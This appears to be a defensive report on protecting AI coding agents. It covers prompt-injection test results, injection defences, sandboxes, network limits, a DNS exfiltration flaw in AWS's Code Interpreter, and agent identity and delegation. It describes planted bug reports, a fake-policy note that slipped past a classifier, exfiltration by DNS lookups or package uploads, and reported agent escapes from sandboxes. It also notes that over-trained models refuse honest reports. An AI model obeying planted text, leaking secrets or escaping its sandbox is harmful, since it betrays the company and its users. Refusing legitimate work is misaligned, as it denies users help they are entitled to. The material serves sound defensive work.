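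Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and all of them are now old. Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers also publish injection results when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. The technology news site VentureBeat reported such figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported them for other Claude models in articles including *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the Chinese journalist 鲍 reported figures for the two GPT-6 models that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in October 2026.

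| Model | Test | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% succeed at 1 attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% succeed | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% within 200 (57.1% with extra safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 5.5% within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
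| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 2.0% within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 97.13% robust | 鲍 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 95.80% robust | 鲍 |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared fairly because both faced Gray Swan's test with the same number of attempts. Most other comparisons in the table are not fair. The two results for Opus 4.6 show how much a single model's score depends on the setting, so the coding figure is the relevant one for a company with a coding agent. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test the GPT-6 models, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

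A model with a perfect score on one test can also fail a harder one. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor describes its own benchmark as the only one known to achieve successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a reason to find such attacks because it sells security services, but criminals have reasons to find them too.

### The arithmetic of repetition

A low success rate protects a company only if attackers make few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anyone can file a report in the repair agent's tracker, and an attacker can easily file a thousand.

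To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the company would need a model that fails about once in 100,000 attacks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 attacks in a row without a success, which is more than the total made against all 13 models in the Gray Swan contest.

Real attempts are not independent. For Opus 4.5, a success rate of 4.7% per attempt would give 38% after ten independent attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some situations are probably much harder to attack than others, so a model that has resisted fifty versions of a request may well resist the next fifty. The formula therefore overstates the risk from one attacker who keeps trying the same thing.

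Dependence also helps the attacker because an attack that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who started with a 0.1% chance per attempt therefore has a roughly even chance when reusing a successful attack, and can try the same text on every company that uses the same model. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and defenders may notice the failed attempts.

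### Training and warnings

The most direct defence is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. The developer puts such instructions in the documents of practice tasks and rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying them. The source of the planted instructions matters a lot. MetaSecAlign, which was trained on a prepared set of attacks, let through 2% of the standard attacks in the AgentDojo test set but 96% of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues tuned to it. Nasr and colleagues argue that training helps more when a program keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns. OpenAI's GPT-Red applies much the same idea on a large scale.

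Training a model to resist prompt injection requires no installation by the company using it, but it can make the model too suspicious. According to 鲍, OpenAI found that its newer models sometimes mistook obstacles in a test for prompt injection. A repair agent that made this mistake would refuse honest bug reports whose reproduction steps sound like orders. No training eliminates failures entirely, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with the number of attempts.

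An approach that takes fewer resources is to change the text around the untrusted material. The harness can add markers to the prompt that show the model which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the outside text as a reminder. Both methods cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks to as little as 1%, but more than 95% of tuned attacks still succeeded. A typical successful attack presented the attacker's task as a required step before the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the model is already trying to carry out that request.

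### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads text before the agent does and labels it safe or unsafe. If it labels a bug report unsafe, the harness withholds the report from the agent. Companies can add a classifier to any agent without changing the main model. Goel's content filter, which left half of the runs unsafe, is this type of defence.

| Defence | Method | Success of tuned attacks |
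|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier screens the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Nasr and colleagues explain the weakness with an attack that got past one of the classifiers. The attack was a short note stating that company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain temporary file. The note is not suspicious in itself, and only someone who knows the company's policies could tell that it is false. A classifier strict enough to catch it would also block many legitimate notes.

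When attacks are rare, a classifier can block more legitimate tasks than attacks. Suppose the repair agent receives 5,000 honest reports and 5 planted ones in a year, and a classifier catches four of the five planted reports but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. The company loses 100 real bug reports to stop four attacks. The classifier may still be worth using, particularly if a person reviews the flagged reports. Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, though they found that stacking several did not solve the problem.

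### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Because the model will sometimes be fooled, the remaining defences use ordinary software to control what happens next. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL splits the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line.

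1. A privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls the task needs.
2. The interpreter runs this program. When a step depends on outside text, such as finding a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
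4. Before each tool call, it checks these records against written rules. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came out of a stranger's email.

Even if the email completely deceives the quarantined model, it cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. This protection is much closer to a parameterised query than anything training can achieve. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without any defence.

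A loss of seven points is modest, but it is an average, and some tasks suffer more than others. The design works well when the user's request already implies the steps, as in "send Bob the notes from Tuesday's meeting", but badly when the agent has to read something before it can work out the steps, as in "deal with whatever is in my inbox". The repair agent's job is of the second kind. The privileged model could plan in advance to read the report, find the relevant file, edit it, run the tests and open a pull request, but it could not plan for a bug that turns out to need a change to the database.

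CaMeL also does not stop attackers from manipulating the values themselves. A false date in an email remains false after the quarantined model extracts it, and the rules protect only against dangers that someone anticipated.

The record-keeping in CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, a technique much older than language models. The system gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for whether its contents are secret. Anything made from several pieces takes the strictest label of each kind, so a patch made from a public report and private code is both untrusted and secret. Fixed rules then prevent secret data from leaving the company and untrusted data from triggering actions with serious consequences. The session properties in the scheme by Parkinson and colleagues are a coarser version, with labels for the whole session instead of each piece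 of data.

Labels only get stricter, so by the end of a long task everything tends to be labelled untrusted and secret. Once the repair agent has read a public report, all of its later output depends on text written by a stranger. A strict rule would then stop it from starting the pipeline again in that session, even to install a fix for a bug it found by itself. Tracking each value separately lets the agent do more, but only while the model that makes the decisions has not read the untrusted text.

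The company could regain some of that freedom by using a short form whose fields are each filled from a fixed list. One session, with no access to private code, would read the report and fill in fields such as the affected page, the kind of input that causes the crash and the error code. A second session would see the form and the code but never the report. The form could describe many ordinary bugs, such as a crash caused by an apostrophe in a customer's name, but it would have no room for a paragraph about diagnostic procedures. Adding a free-text field would let the stranger's instructions back in, so bugs that need a paragraph of explanation would have to go to a programmer.

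Dziemian et al. and David C both recommend relying more on such designs than on the model's own resistance. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The repair agent can tolerate a good deal of risk while it only proposes changes on a branch, where a programmer can discard them, but much less while it holds the pipeline token. That token is the easiest part of its authority to remove.

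## Sandboxes and network limits

If a stranger's bug report does take over the repair agent, the damage depends partly on where the agent's commands run. Isolation limits what a program can reach, such as files, other programs and network addresses. For example, the company can block the container's connection to the deployment pipeline. Permissions limit what a program can do with a service it has reached. For example, the company can issue a token that lets the agent read the pipeline's log but not start the pipeline.

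Isolating an agent and limiting its permissions cannot replace each other. A well-isolated container whose only open connection is to the code host can still overwrite the repository if it holds a token that allows this. A container with an open network can send out any private code it has already downloaded, even if its token is harmless. Together, isolation and permissions determine the agent's blast radius, which is everything someone could harm by misusing it.

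### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls a computer's memory, files and network connections. Programs request access to these through system calls. The main isolation technologies differ in which kernel handles these calls.

An agent's code running in a container uses the host machine's kernel, which all the other containers on that machine share. A bug in that kernel may let a program escape its container and get into all the others. Operators can block risky system calls, but ordinary software needs many of them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 different system calls for a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux. A filter that allows enough calls to keep programs working therefore leaves much of the kernel exposed.

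gVisor is an open-source program that imitates the Linux kernel. It intercepts the agent's system calls and handles them itself, making only a limited set of calls to the host. According to the gVisor project, an attacker would have to break both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which the host treats as untrusted. Ordinary virtual machines take seconds to start, which is too long for many short jobs. AWS built Firecracker to run much smaller ones, called microVMs, by leaving out most features of typical virtual machine software. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a common alternative. The agent-hosting services E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker, according to *SideKernel* (2026).

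| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel the agent's code calls | The host's | gVisor's imitation | Its own |
| Barrier between the agent and the host | The host's kernel | gVisor, then the host's kernel | The software that runs the virtual machine |
| Speed | Close to normal | Slower files, network and system calls; normal calculation | Starts in under 125 milliseconds; under 5 MB of extra memory |
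| Compatibility | Most Linux software, unless a filter blocks it | Only the Linux features that gVisor has rebuilt | Most Linux software, but not Windows |

gVisor's costs depend heavily on the job. gVisor (2021) put the overhead of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for an ordinary call. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new connection and file reads that take 20–40% longer. That hardly matters to an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from its model. The repair agent would notice it more, because building and testing software involves opening a great many files. *Sandlock* (2026) also warns of compatibility problems with build tools.

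A microVM is probably the best default for code that strangers can influence, but it is not escape-proof. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents exploited bugs and misconfigurations to escape both containers and virtual machines. None of these technologies determines which outside addresses the agent may contact, so the company has to set those limits separately.

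### Controlling what leaves

Egress control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. The safest starting point is default deny, where the network blocks every connection except those on an allowlist. The repair agent's container would need at least two entries on that list, one for the code host and one for a package registry (a public server that distributes ready-made software components).

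A list of addresses does not distinguish good uses of an address from bad ones. It also works poorly at the level of system calls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker look alike there, because each is an encrypted connection to a numerical address. AgentBouncer therefore blocks direct connections to the outside and sends all traffic through a proxy, a program that receives each request, checks it and passes it on. The proxy can see the full web address, the contents, and whether the request fetches or sends data.

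*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy of this kind, built for training a model. Its rules can match a particular path on a site, and it returns a reason with each refusal so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. It also has a mode that logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. A company could run the repair agent in a mode like this for a few weeks to find out what belongs on the allowlist.

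Suppose the company allows access only to the code host and the registry, and an attacker plants a report instructing the agent to send out a configuration file. Because the registry also accepts uploads, the attacker can include an upload token in the report, and the agent can publish the file as a new package. The code host carries the same risk, because the attacker can have a repository there too. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, compared several systems for testing coding agents and found that none of them, including their own, fully prevents this misuse of permitted services.

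A rule that limits the agent to downloading from the registry and to using one repository on the code host closes both routes. Downloads can still leak a little information. An attacker who owns two packages and watches their public download counts could learn one bit each time the agent chooses between them.

The company can avoid the public registry by running a mirror, its own server with copies of the packages it uses. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* sends package requests to internal mirrors or fixed snapshots and logs each sandbox's requests. With a fixed snapshot, the agent has no outside server to contact. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand is less secure because it passes the agent's requests on to the internet and can have flaws of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted environment in July 2026 through an unknown flaw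 in a package cache.

Name lookups are easier to overlook. Before a program can connect to a website, it has to use the domain name system (DNS) to turn the site's name into a numerical address. The local DNS server usually passes an unfamiliar name along until the query reaches a server run by the domain's owner. If the repair agent looks up a name that begins with part of the configuration file and ends with the attacker's domain, the attacker receives that part of the file, even if the firewall then blocks the connection.

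### Keeping secrets behind a proxy

A proxy can also hold the agent's credentials. Nvidia's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, works this way, and Abdollahi and colleagues build on it. For the repair agent, the steps would be:

1. The company stores the repository token in the proxy, and the container gets no token.
2. The agent sends its changes to the code host without a credential. The container's only route out leads to the proxy.
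3. The proxy checks the request against the company's rules.
4. If the rules allow it, the proxy adds the token and forwards the request.

As with Anthropic's hosted service, this makes the token harder to steal but does not prevent its misuse. Abdollahi and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover the misuse of authorised services.

A proxy of this kind has to read encrypted traffic, so the company installs its own security certificate in the sandbox to make programs accept the proxy as the site they are connecting to. The Beam team had to add its certificate to several separate lists and configure common package managers to use it. Because the proxy can read all the traffic and may hold all the secrets, it is an attractive target.

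Airlock protects the proxy by running it in a second virtual machine that hardware isolates from both the agent's machine and the host. Even if the agent takes over its own machine completely, its file and network requests still have to go through the proxy's machine. In the prototype, this reduced the data transfer rate between the two machines by 51–70%. The prototype ran on a small development board, so the slowdown on a cloud server is unknown.

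### What the cloud providers document

AWS documents its isolation in the most detail. AgentCore Runtime uses each microVM for only one session, so a planted program cannot remain there until the next bug report. This does not affect changes that the agent has already sent to the repository.

The microVM also separates AWS's customers from one another, but separating a customer's own users is partly the customer's job. AWS does not check which user a session belongs to. If a company's software attaches the wrong session ID to a request, one user can enter another's session even when the microVM's isolation works. Isolation is weaker still when agents run on machines in the customer's account, because AWS also lets agents on the same machine share files.

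Unlike the proxy design, AgentCore Runtime lets the agent's code access the role's credentials. At first, a single plain web request could retrieve them. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that an attacker could steal them without running any code, by tricking an agent's software into opening the wrong address. Since February 2026, newly deployed agents have had to request a session token first. This blocks many such attacks, but code inside the machine can still request the token.

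According to gVisor's *Production guide*, Google uses gVisor in GKE Sandbox, an option for companies that run containers on its cloud, and supplies a version tuned for that service. GKE Sandbox is a tool for building a platform, so the customer still has to arrange the agent's sessions and credentials. On Microsoft's agent platform, the customer supplies a container image but can't tell from this how strongly the platform isolates the running agent. Agache and colleagues note that people use "container" both for a way of packaging software and for a way of isolating it. Amazon's AgentCore Runtime also accepts container images, and runs them in microVMs. A customer comparing the three providers should ask which kernel the agent's code calls, whether that code can read the role's credentials, and which network connections are open by default.

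### The flaw in Amazon's Code Interpreter

AgentCore also includes Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code an agent has written, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It has three network modes. Public mode gives the code access to the internet, VPC mode connects it to a private network that the customer controls, and Sandbox mode was originally described as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

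In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust told AWS that code in Sandbox mode could still look up any domain name on the internet. BeyondTrust (2026) used these lookups to build a working two-way channel. Each lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded data, or 45 bytes, so sending a 9-kilobyte configuration file would take 200 lookups. Commands came back disguised as IP addresses, three characters at a time. The attacker first had to get code running in the interpreter, but the interpreter is designed to run code, so a planted instruction in a spreadsheet or a poisoned package could be enough.

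The microVM held throughout, but the network boundary around it failed. Permissions then determined how much an attacker could take. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read all the account's files in S3, Amazon's storage service, and all the passwords and keys in the account's secrets store.

AWS reproduced the problem within days and released a fix in November, but then withdrew it and in December decided to change the documentation instead. It rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and sent the researcher a $100 gift card. It said publicly that the service was "operating as expected", because the interpreter needed name lookups to reach S3. Unit 42 had meanwhile found the same flaw independently. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS fixed the flaw on 15 April.

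AWS had an engineering reason for allowing lookups, though the eventual fix shows that it did not have to allow all of them. Customers who had relied on the original promise had no way to know about the exception. AWS's *Resource management* now accurately describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access".

Code in Sandbox mode can still send data out through S3. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that this code can read and write storage folders belonging to any AWS customer, including an attacker, even if the interpreter has no role. Sonrai used this access to build another two-way channel, but does not call it a vulnerability, because S3 access is a documented feature and AWS cannot know which folders each customer needs. In VPC mode, a customer can restrict the interpreter to named folders.

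Gębala reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that VPC mode still leaked name lookups on 26 April 2026 unless the customer had added a DNS firewall. A company that moved to VPC mode because of the original flaw, without adding the firewall, may have been worse off than one that stayed in the repaired Sandbox mode.

### Does a good sandbox make injection harmless?

The argument for relying on a sandbox is that an agent can do harm only through the channels open to it, so if the company closes all the unnecessary ones, an attacker who controls the agent has no way to do harm.

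This is nearly right for some tasks. An agent that adds up a spreadsheet in a fresh microVM, with no credentials or network, can do little worse than return a false total. But it holds only if the channels a task needs are harmless, and many tasks need one that is not. The strictest policy of Davidovich and colleagues made only a few coding tasks impossible, and those tasks required something it forbade. An agent that answers customers' emails has to be able to send email, and the gVisor project warns that an attacker inside a sandbox keeps whatever access the sandbox has.

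The company could seal the repair agent's container fairly tightly by working in two phases, as the cloud version of Codex does. The container would download the code and packages, then lose its network connection before the model reads the bug report. The switch to the second phase should also close any connection left open from the first, as it does in the system that *Avalon-M1* describes. The harness would collect the finished patch from outside the container. An attacker who planted a bug report would then have great difficulty getting the configuration files out.

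The agent's job is to produce the patch, so the patch still has to leave the container. It can contain a back door, or code that sends the configuration files to the attacker once the pipeline has installed it on the live machines, where the sandbox's rules no longer apply. The company therefore has to inspect the patch before the pipeline runs it, even if nothing else can leave the container.

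## Agent identity and delegated access

The repair agent sends its patch to the code host with a repository token. The token shows that the sender may write to the repository, but does not identify the sender or whoever asked for the change. A company needs both identities to limit what one person can do through an agent and to find out who caused a bad change.

### Who sent the patch?

Suppose a programmer called Priya assigns the apostrophe bug to the agent, which fixes it and sends the patch to a new branch. Identification is the name the sender gives, such as "repair agent, session 4172". Authentication is checking that the name is true, for instance through a digital signature that only the agent's harness can make. Authorisation is deciding whether a sender with that name may write to that branch. That decision depends on delegation, in which Priya, who may write to the whole repository,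 gives the agent the right to write to one branch for one afternoon.

Authentication, authorisation and delegation can each hold without the others. An agent can prove its identity and still be refused access, and a thief with a stolen token has authorisation without proving any identity. Priya cannot delegate a right she lacks, even if the agent's signature is valid.

As first designed, the repair agent has no user like Priya to delegate rights to it. A member of the public starts each session by filing a report but has no rights in the private repository to pass on, so the agent acts on the company's authority alone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, points out that one agent may alternate between working independently and working for a user. The company should probably give the two kinds of session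 different accounts, because limits based on a user's rights can't restrict an agent that is working independently.

### How shared credentials hide who did what

Suppose instead that the repair agent, a release script and five programmers all use one account with the same three-year-old key. A back door appears in the code, and the log shows only that it was added from the shared account at 03:12. The agent may have added it after reading a planted report, or it may have been a programmer, or a thief who found the key in an old configuration file. The company can't cut off one of them without cutting off the rest. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* argues that a company can't hold an agent to account or withdraw its authority unless it can tell which agent acted and who authorised it.

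If an agent has its own account, the log shows which agent acted, but if forty employees use that agent, it doesn't show which of them made the request. Some companies instead let the agent work under the employee's own login. The agent's actions then look just like the employee's in the audit record, a problem that IBM's *Agentic AI identity management* also describes. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". Sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who carried out a transaction, which matters most for payments and health records.

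Long-lived keys make the problem worse because copies accumulate. NIST notes that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token that expires after ten minutes is much less useful to someone who finds it there. Proof of possession adds further protection by requiring the program to sign each request with a private key that matches the token, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Both measures limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but they do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing its own.

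### OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE

Companies can build most of an agent identity system from three existing standards. OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. An authorisation server obtains the person's consent and issues an access token that lists what the application may do. According to South, the Model Context Protocol was first designed without authentication and later adopted OAuth.

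OpenID Connect extends OAuth with a second token that identifies who logged in. With OAuth alone, an application can have permission to read a repository without reliable confirmation of who granted it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) identifies running software instead of people. A SPIFFE system checks facts about a program, such as which container image it started from, and issues it a cryptographic identity that is usually short-lived. The program needs no stored password to obtain its first credential, so an attacker who searches the container will not find such a password. SPIFFE can establish that a request comes from the repair agent's harness, but the company must still decide what the harness may do.

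A name can also be too general. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards. Its working groups discussed how people had not clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. If five repair sessions run at once and one has read a planted report, the company needs that copy's name to stop it without stopping the other four.

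### A token exchange, step by step

An extension of OAuth called token exchange combines the user's identity with the agent's. Suppose Priya asks the repair agent why a program crashes.

1. Priya logs in through the company's identity provider, which issues a token that names her.
2. The harness obtains its own credential, for example through SPIFFE, which names the repair agent.
3. The harness sends both to the authorisation server and asks to read one repository on Priya's behalf.
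4. The server verifies both credentials. It then checks that Priya may read the repository, that the agent may read it too, and that Priya or a company policy allows the agent to act for her.
5. The server issues a new token, which names Priya as the subject and the repair agent as the actor. It works only at the code host, permits only reading in that repository and expires after ten minutes.
6. The harness presents the new token. The code host checks its signature, expiry date, intended recipient and permissions, and records that the repair agent read the files for Priya.

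The standard specifies the format of the exchange but leaves most of the rules in step 4 to the company. It also allows the server to issue a token that names only Priya. The agent then impersonates her, and the log still doesn't distinguish its actions from hers. South wants true delegation to replace impersonation, so that an agent can prove what its user has allowed and still be distinguished from that user. The harness should make the exchange outside the container, because Priya's first token may give access to much more than one repository.

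Many agents reach their tools through an MCP server, which has to log in to the service behind it. South found in 2025 that the protocol had not fully standardised this second login and that developers often wrote their own. If the server logs in with an account that has full access to the service, the narrow token from step 5 does not limit access to anything beyond the server.

### Three repositories or four hundred

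Suppose Priya has permission to read 3 repositories and the agent's own account has permission to read 400, including those 3. How many repositories Priya can read through the agent depends on the design.

| Design | Repositories Priya can read through the agent | Name in the code host's log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses its own account for everyone | 400 | Agent |
| The same, but the model has instructions to respect each user's rights | 3 if the model complies, 400 if someone fools it | Agent |
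| Agent uses Priya's login | 3 | Priya |
| Token exchange, limited to what both may read | 3 | Agent, for Priya |
| Token exchange, limited to the task | 1 | Agent, for Priya |

The first design gives Priya 397 repositories that the company never meant her to see. It's the company-wide assistant from Goel's third scenario.

Using Priya's own login also gives the agent access to the right number of repositories, but the login may open her email and the deployment pipeline too, so a compromise could do more damage than the table suggests. Token exchange avoids this if the server grants only the rights that Priya and the agent both have. If the agent's account covered just two of Priya's repositories, the agent could reach only those two when working for her.

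The approaches in the last two rows have a weakness if the harness keeps a working credential for the 400-repository account, because an attacker who takes over the harness can skip the exchange and use that credential. The company has to ensure that the agent's account can read a repository only in combination with a user's token. Even then, an attacker who stayed in the harness all day could collect the tokens of everyone who used the agent that day.

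### NIST's project and the alternatives

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, builds working examples of security methods from commercial products. In February 2026 it proposed a project on agents and asked the public for comments. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out five areas of interest:

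- identifying agents, so that systems can distinguish them from people
- authorising what they do
- linking agents to the users who delegate access to them
- logging actions under the agent's identity
- tracking where prompts and data came from.

The last item goes beyond ordinary identity management. If a code host had information that a stranger's text had shaped a patch, it could hold the patch for review even though the agent's credentials were valid.

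Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or change with each task. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user may be allowed to see each piece but not the combined answer. The project starts with agents inside organisations, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. One of its three possible use cases is software development and deployment, which would include the repair agent.

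The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In its response, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asked for ways to authorise an agent for a specific task without exposing the user's main credentials.

The August blog post drew on these comments. Besides shared and long-lived credentials, it criticises overly broad access, agents that run under a person's local computer account, and too much reliance on human approval. It argues that identity specialists have fought these habits for decades and that the standards to replace them already exist. On 27 October, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy followed it with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), which the August post had announced as an account of the principles behind durable agent design. The centre ultimately plans a practice guide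 with examples built in its own laboratories.

South largely shares NIST's confidence in existing standards but is more specific about their limits. OAuth works well when one organisation controls everything and the user is waiting for the result. It may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, keeps working long after the user has left, or serves several people at once. For example, Priya might ask the repair agent a question in a chat channel that a colleague with different access rights also reads. To be safe, the agent must answer using only information that everyone in the channel may see, and the amount of such information shrinks with each new member. South found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

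The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, takes a less conservative view. It argues that traditional identity management was designed for long-lived human accounts and so doesn't fit agents. It proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity, bound to verifiable facts such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking it afresh at every critical operation. If someone swapped the repair agent's harness for an altered copy, the signature would no longer match and the company could cut the copy off. But an agent hijacked by a planted bug report would still pass the check, because the report changes neither the code nor the model. A company that rents its model over the network would also depend on the developer for the model's signature.

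*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) goes further and calls OAuth and OpenID Connect "fundamentally inadequate" for large systems of interacting agents. This seems wrong for the repair agent, which works inside one company, where a single authorisation server can apply all the rules. The criticism is stronger for chains of agents that cross company boundaries. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a more ordinary problem, which is that people expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. The standard a company needs may therefore exist long before its own software supports it.

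### What companies can already buy

Vendors sell parts of these designs. Microsoft's platform, for example, gives each agent a separate identity. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) covers a conference held by the identity company SailPoint, which has a partnership with AWS for AgentCore. Topics included granting access only while a task needs it and assigning every agent a human owner. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia has combined OpenShell with optional hardware monitoring of agents' identity and access. *AI agents expose the gap between identity and authority* (McConvey, 2026) describes three smaller vendors that are moving from checks at login to continuous authorisation.

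Such announcements show what is on sale but give little evidence of how many customers have switched it on. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* notes that the platforms' agent identities each work inside a single trust domain, where one system issues the identity and can see every step. In August 2026, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

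### When one agent starts another

Suppose the repair agent, working for Priya, starts a second agent to write tests. The second agent calls a third, run by another company, to find out how a software package behaves. The easiest design is to pass the repair agent's token to the other two. Both can then do whatever the repair agent can, and the code host's log records their actions as the repair agent's.

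A safer design repeats the token exchange at each step and requests narrower permissions each time. The repair agent may write to one branch, the test-writing agent may only read the repository, and the outside agent may read a single file. A token can record the whole chain, with each actor nested inside the next. Under the token-exchange standard, however, a service may base its access decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and the earlier actors are included only for information. The format does not require each grant to be narrower than the one before, so the authorisation server has to enforce this.

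South considers such chains an unsolved problem because they lack a clear mechanism for narrowing permissions. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development for tokens that would carry authorisation details along a chain and help narrow permissions at each step. The identity vendor WorkOS tells customers whose systems depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer".

Delegation between companies is harder because the outside company's server has to trust tokens from Priya's company, and each company sees only its own part of the log. The outside company may also learn more than it needs from the record of the delegation chain. Flanagan worries that services could use agent identifiers to link one person's activities in different places, and notes that an agent can prove its authority without necessarily revealing who gave it.

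Narrower tokens do not restrict the messages agents send each other. The outside agent returns its answer to the test-writing agent, which returns its tests to the repair agent, and the repair agent can still write to the branch. If the answer contains planted instructions, the outside company may get its change into the code without ever holding a token that allows writing.

### Withdrawing access in the middle of a task

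Suppose the authorisation server issues a one-hour token at 10:00 and Priya moves to another team at 10:05. If the code host checks only the token's signature and expiry, the agent can keep reading Priya's old repositories until 11:00. An agent with a 59-minute session limit, like GitHub's, could finish before the token expires.

Five-minute tokens limit the delay in withdrawing access to five minutes, but they require 12 exchanges an hour. The code host could instead check the token with the authorisation server at every request. Withdrawal would then take effect almost at once, but work would stop whenever the server was down.

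Long tasks can outlast their tokens, as South notes, so the harness needs a way to renew the tokens. If it uses a long-lived credential to do this, the company has to cancel that credential as well as the current token. It also has to cancel the tokens held by agents further down the chain. These keep working after the company cancels the repair agent's token, unless the server has recorded which token each one came from.

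Stopping an agent abruptly can do damage too. If the repair agent's token stops working after the agent has changed a database's format but before it has installed the code that expects the new format, the product may break. The company could prepare a separate clean-up program with only the permissions needed to undo a half-finished change.

### When the goal changes after approval

Priya approves a fix for the apostrophe bug. The agent discovers that the database stores names with apostrophes incorrectly and begins to rewrite the customer records. Its name, code and model haven't changed, and its database token is valid, but checking these can't establish whether Priya would want the records rewritten. A reader commented on NIST's August post that work can drift away from what the person originally granted even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

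Writing the purpose into the token is of limited help, because a database cannot check whether a command serves "fix the apostrophe bug". A list of permitted operations is easier to enforce. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. The harness could compare each tool call with the plan and request new approval for any call outside it. This has the same weakness as CaMeL, because the steps of a repair often cannot be specified until the agent has read the code. A plan broad enough to cover every bug would also allow the agent to rewrite customer records.

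### Identity is not authority

In "Identity Is Not Authority", a response to NIST, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies raises a wider objection. A system can identify an agent, authenticate it and give it access without establishing that it has authority to take a particular action with serious consequences. Flanagan similarly argues that knowing which program is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Prompt injection strengthens this objection because a hijacked agent keeps its identity.

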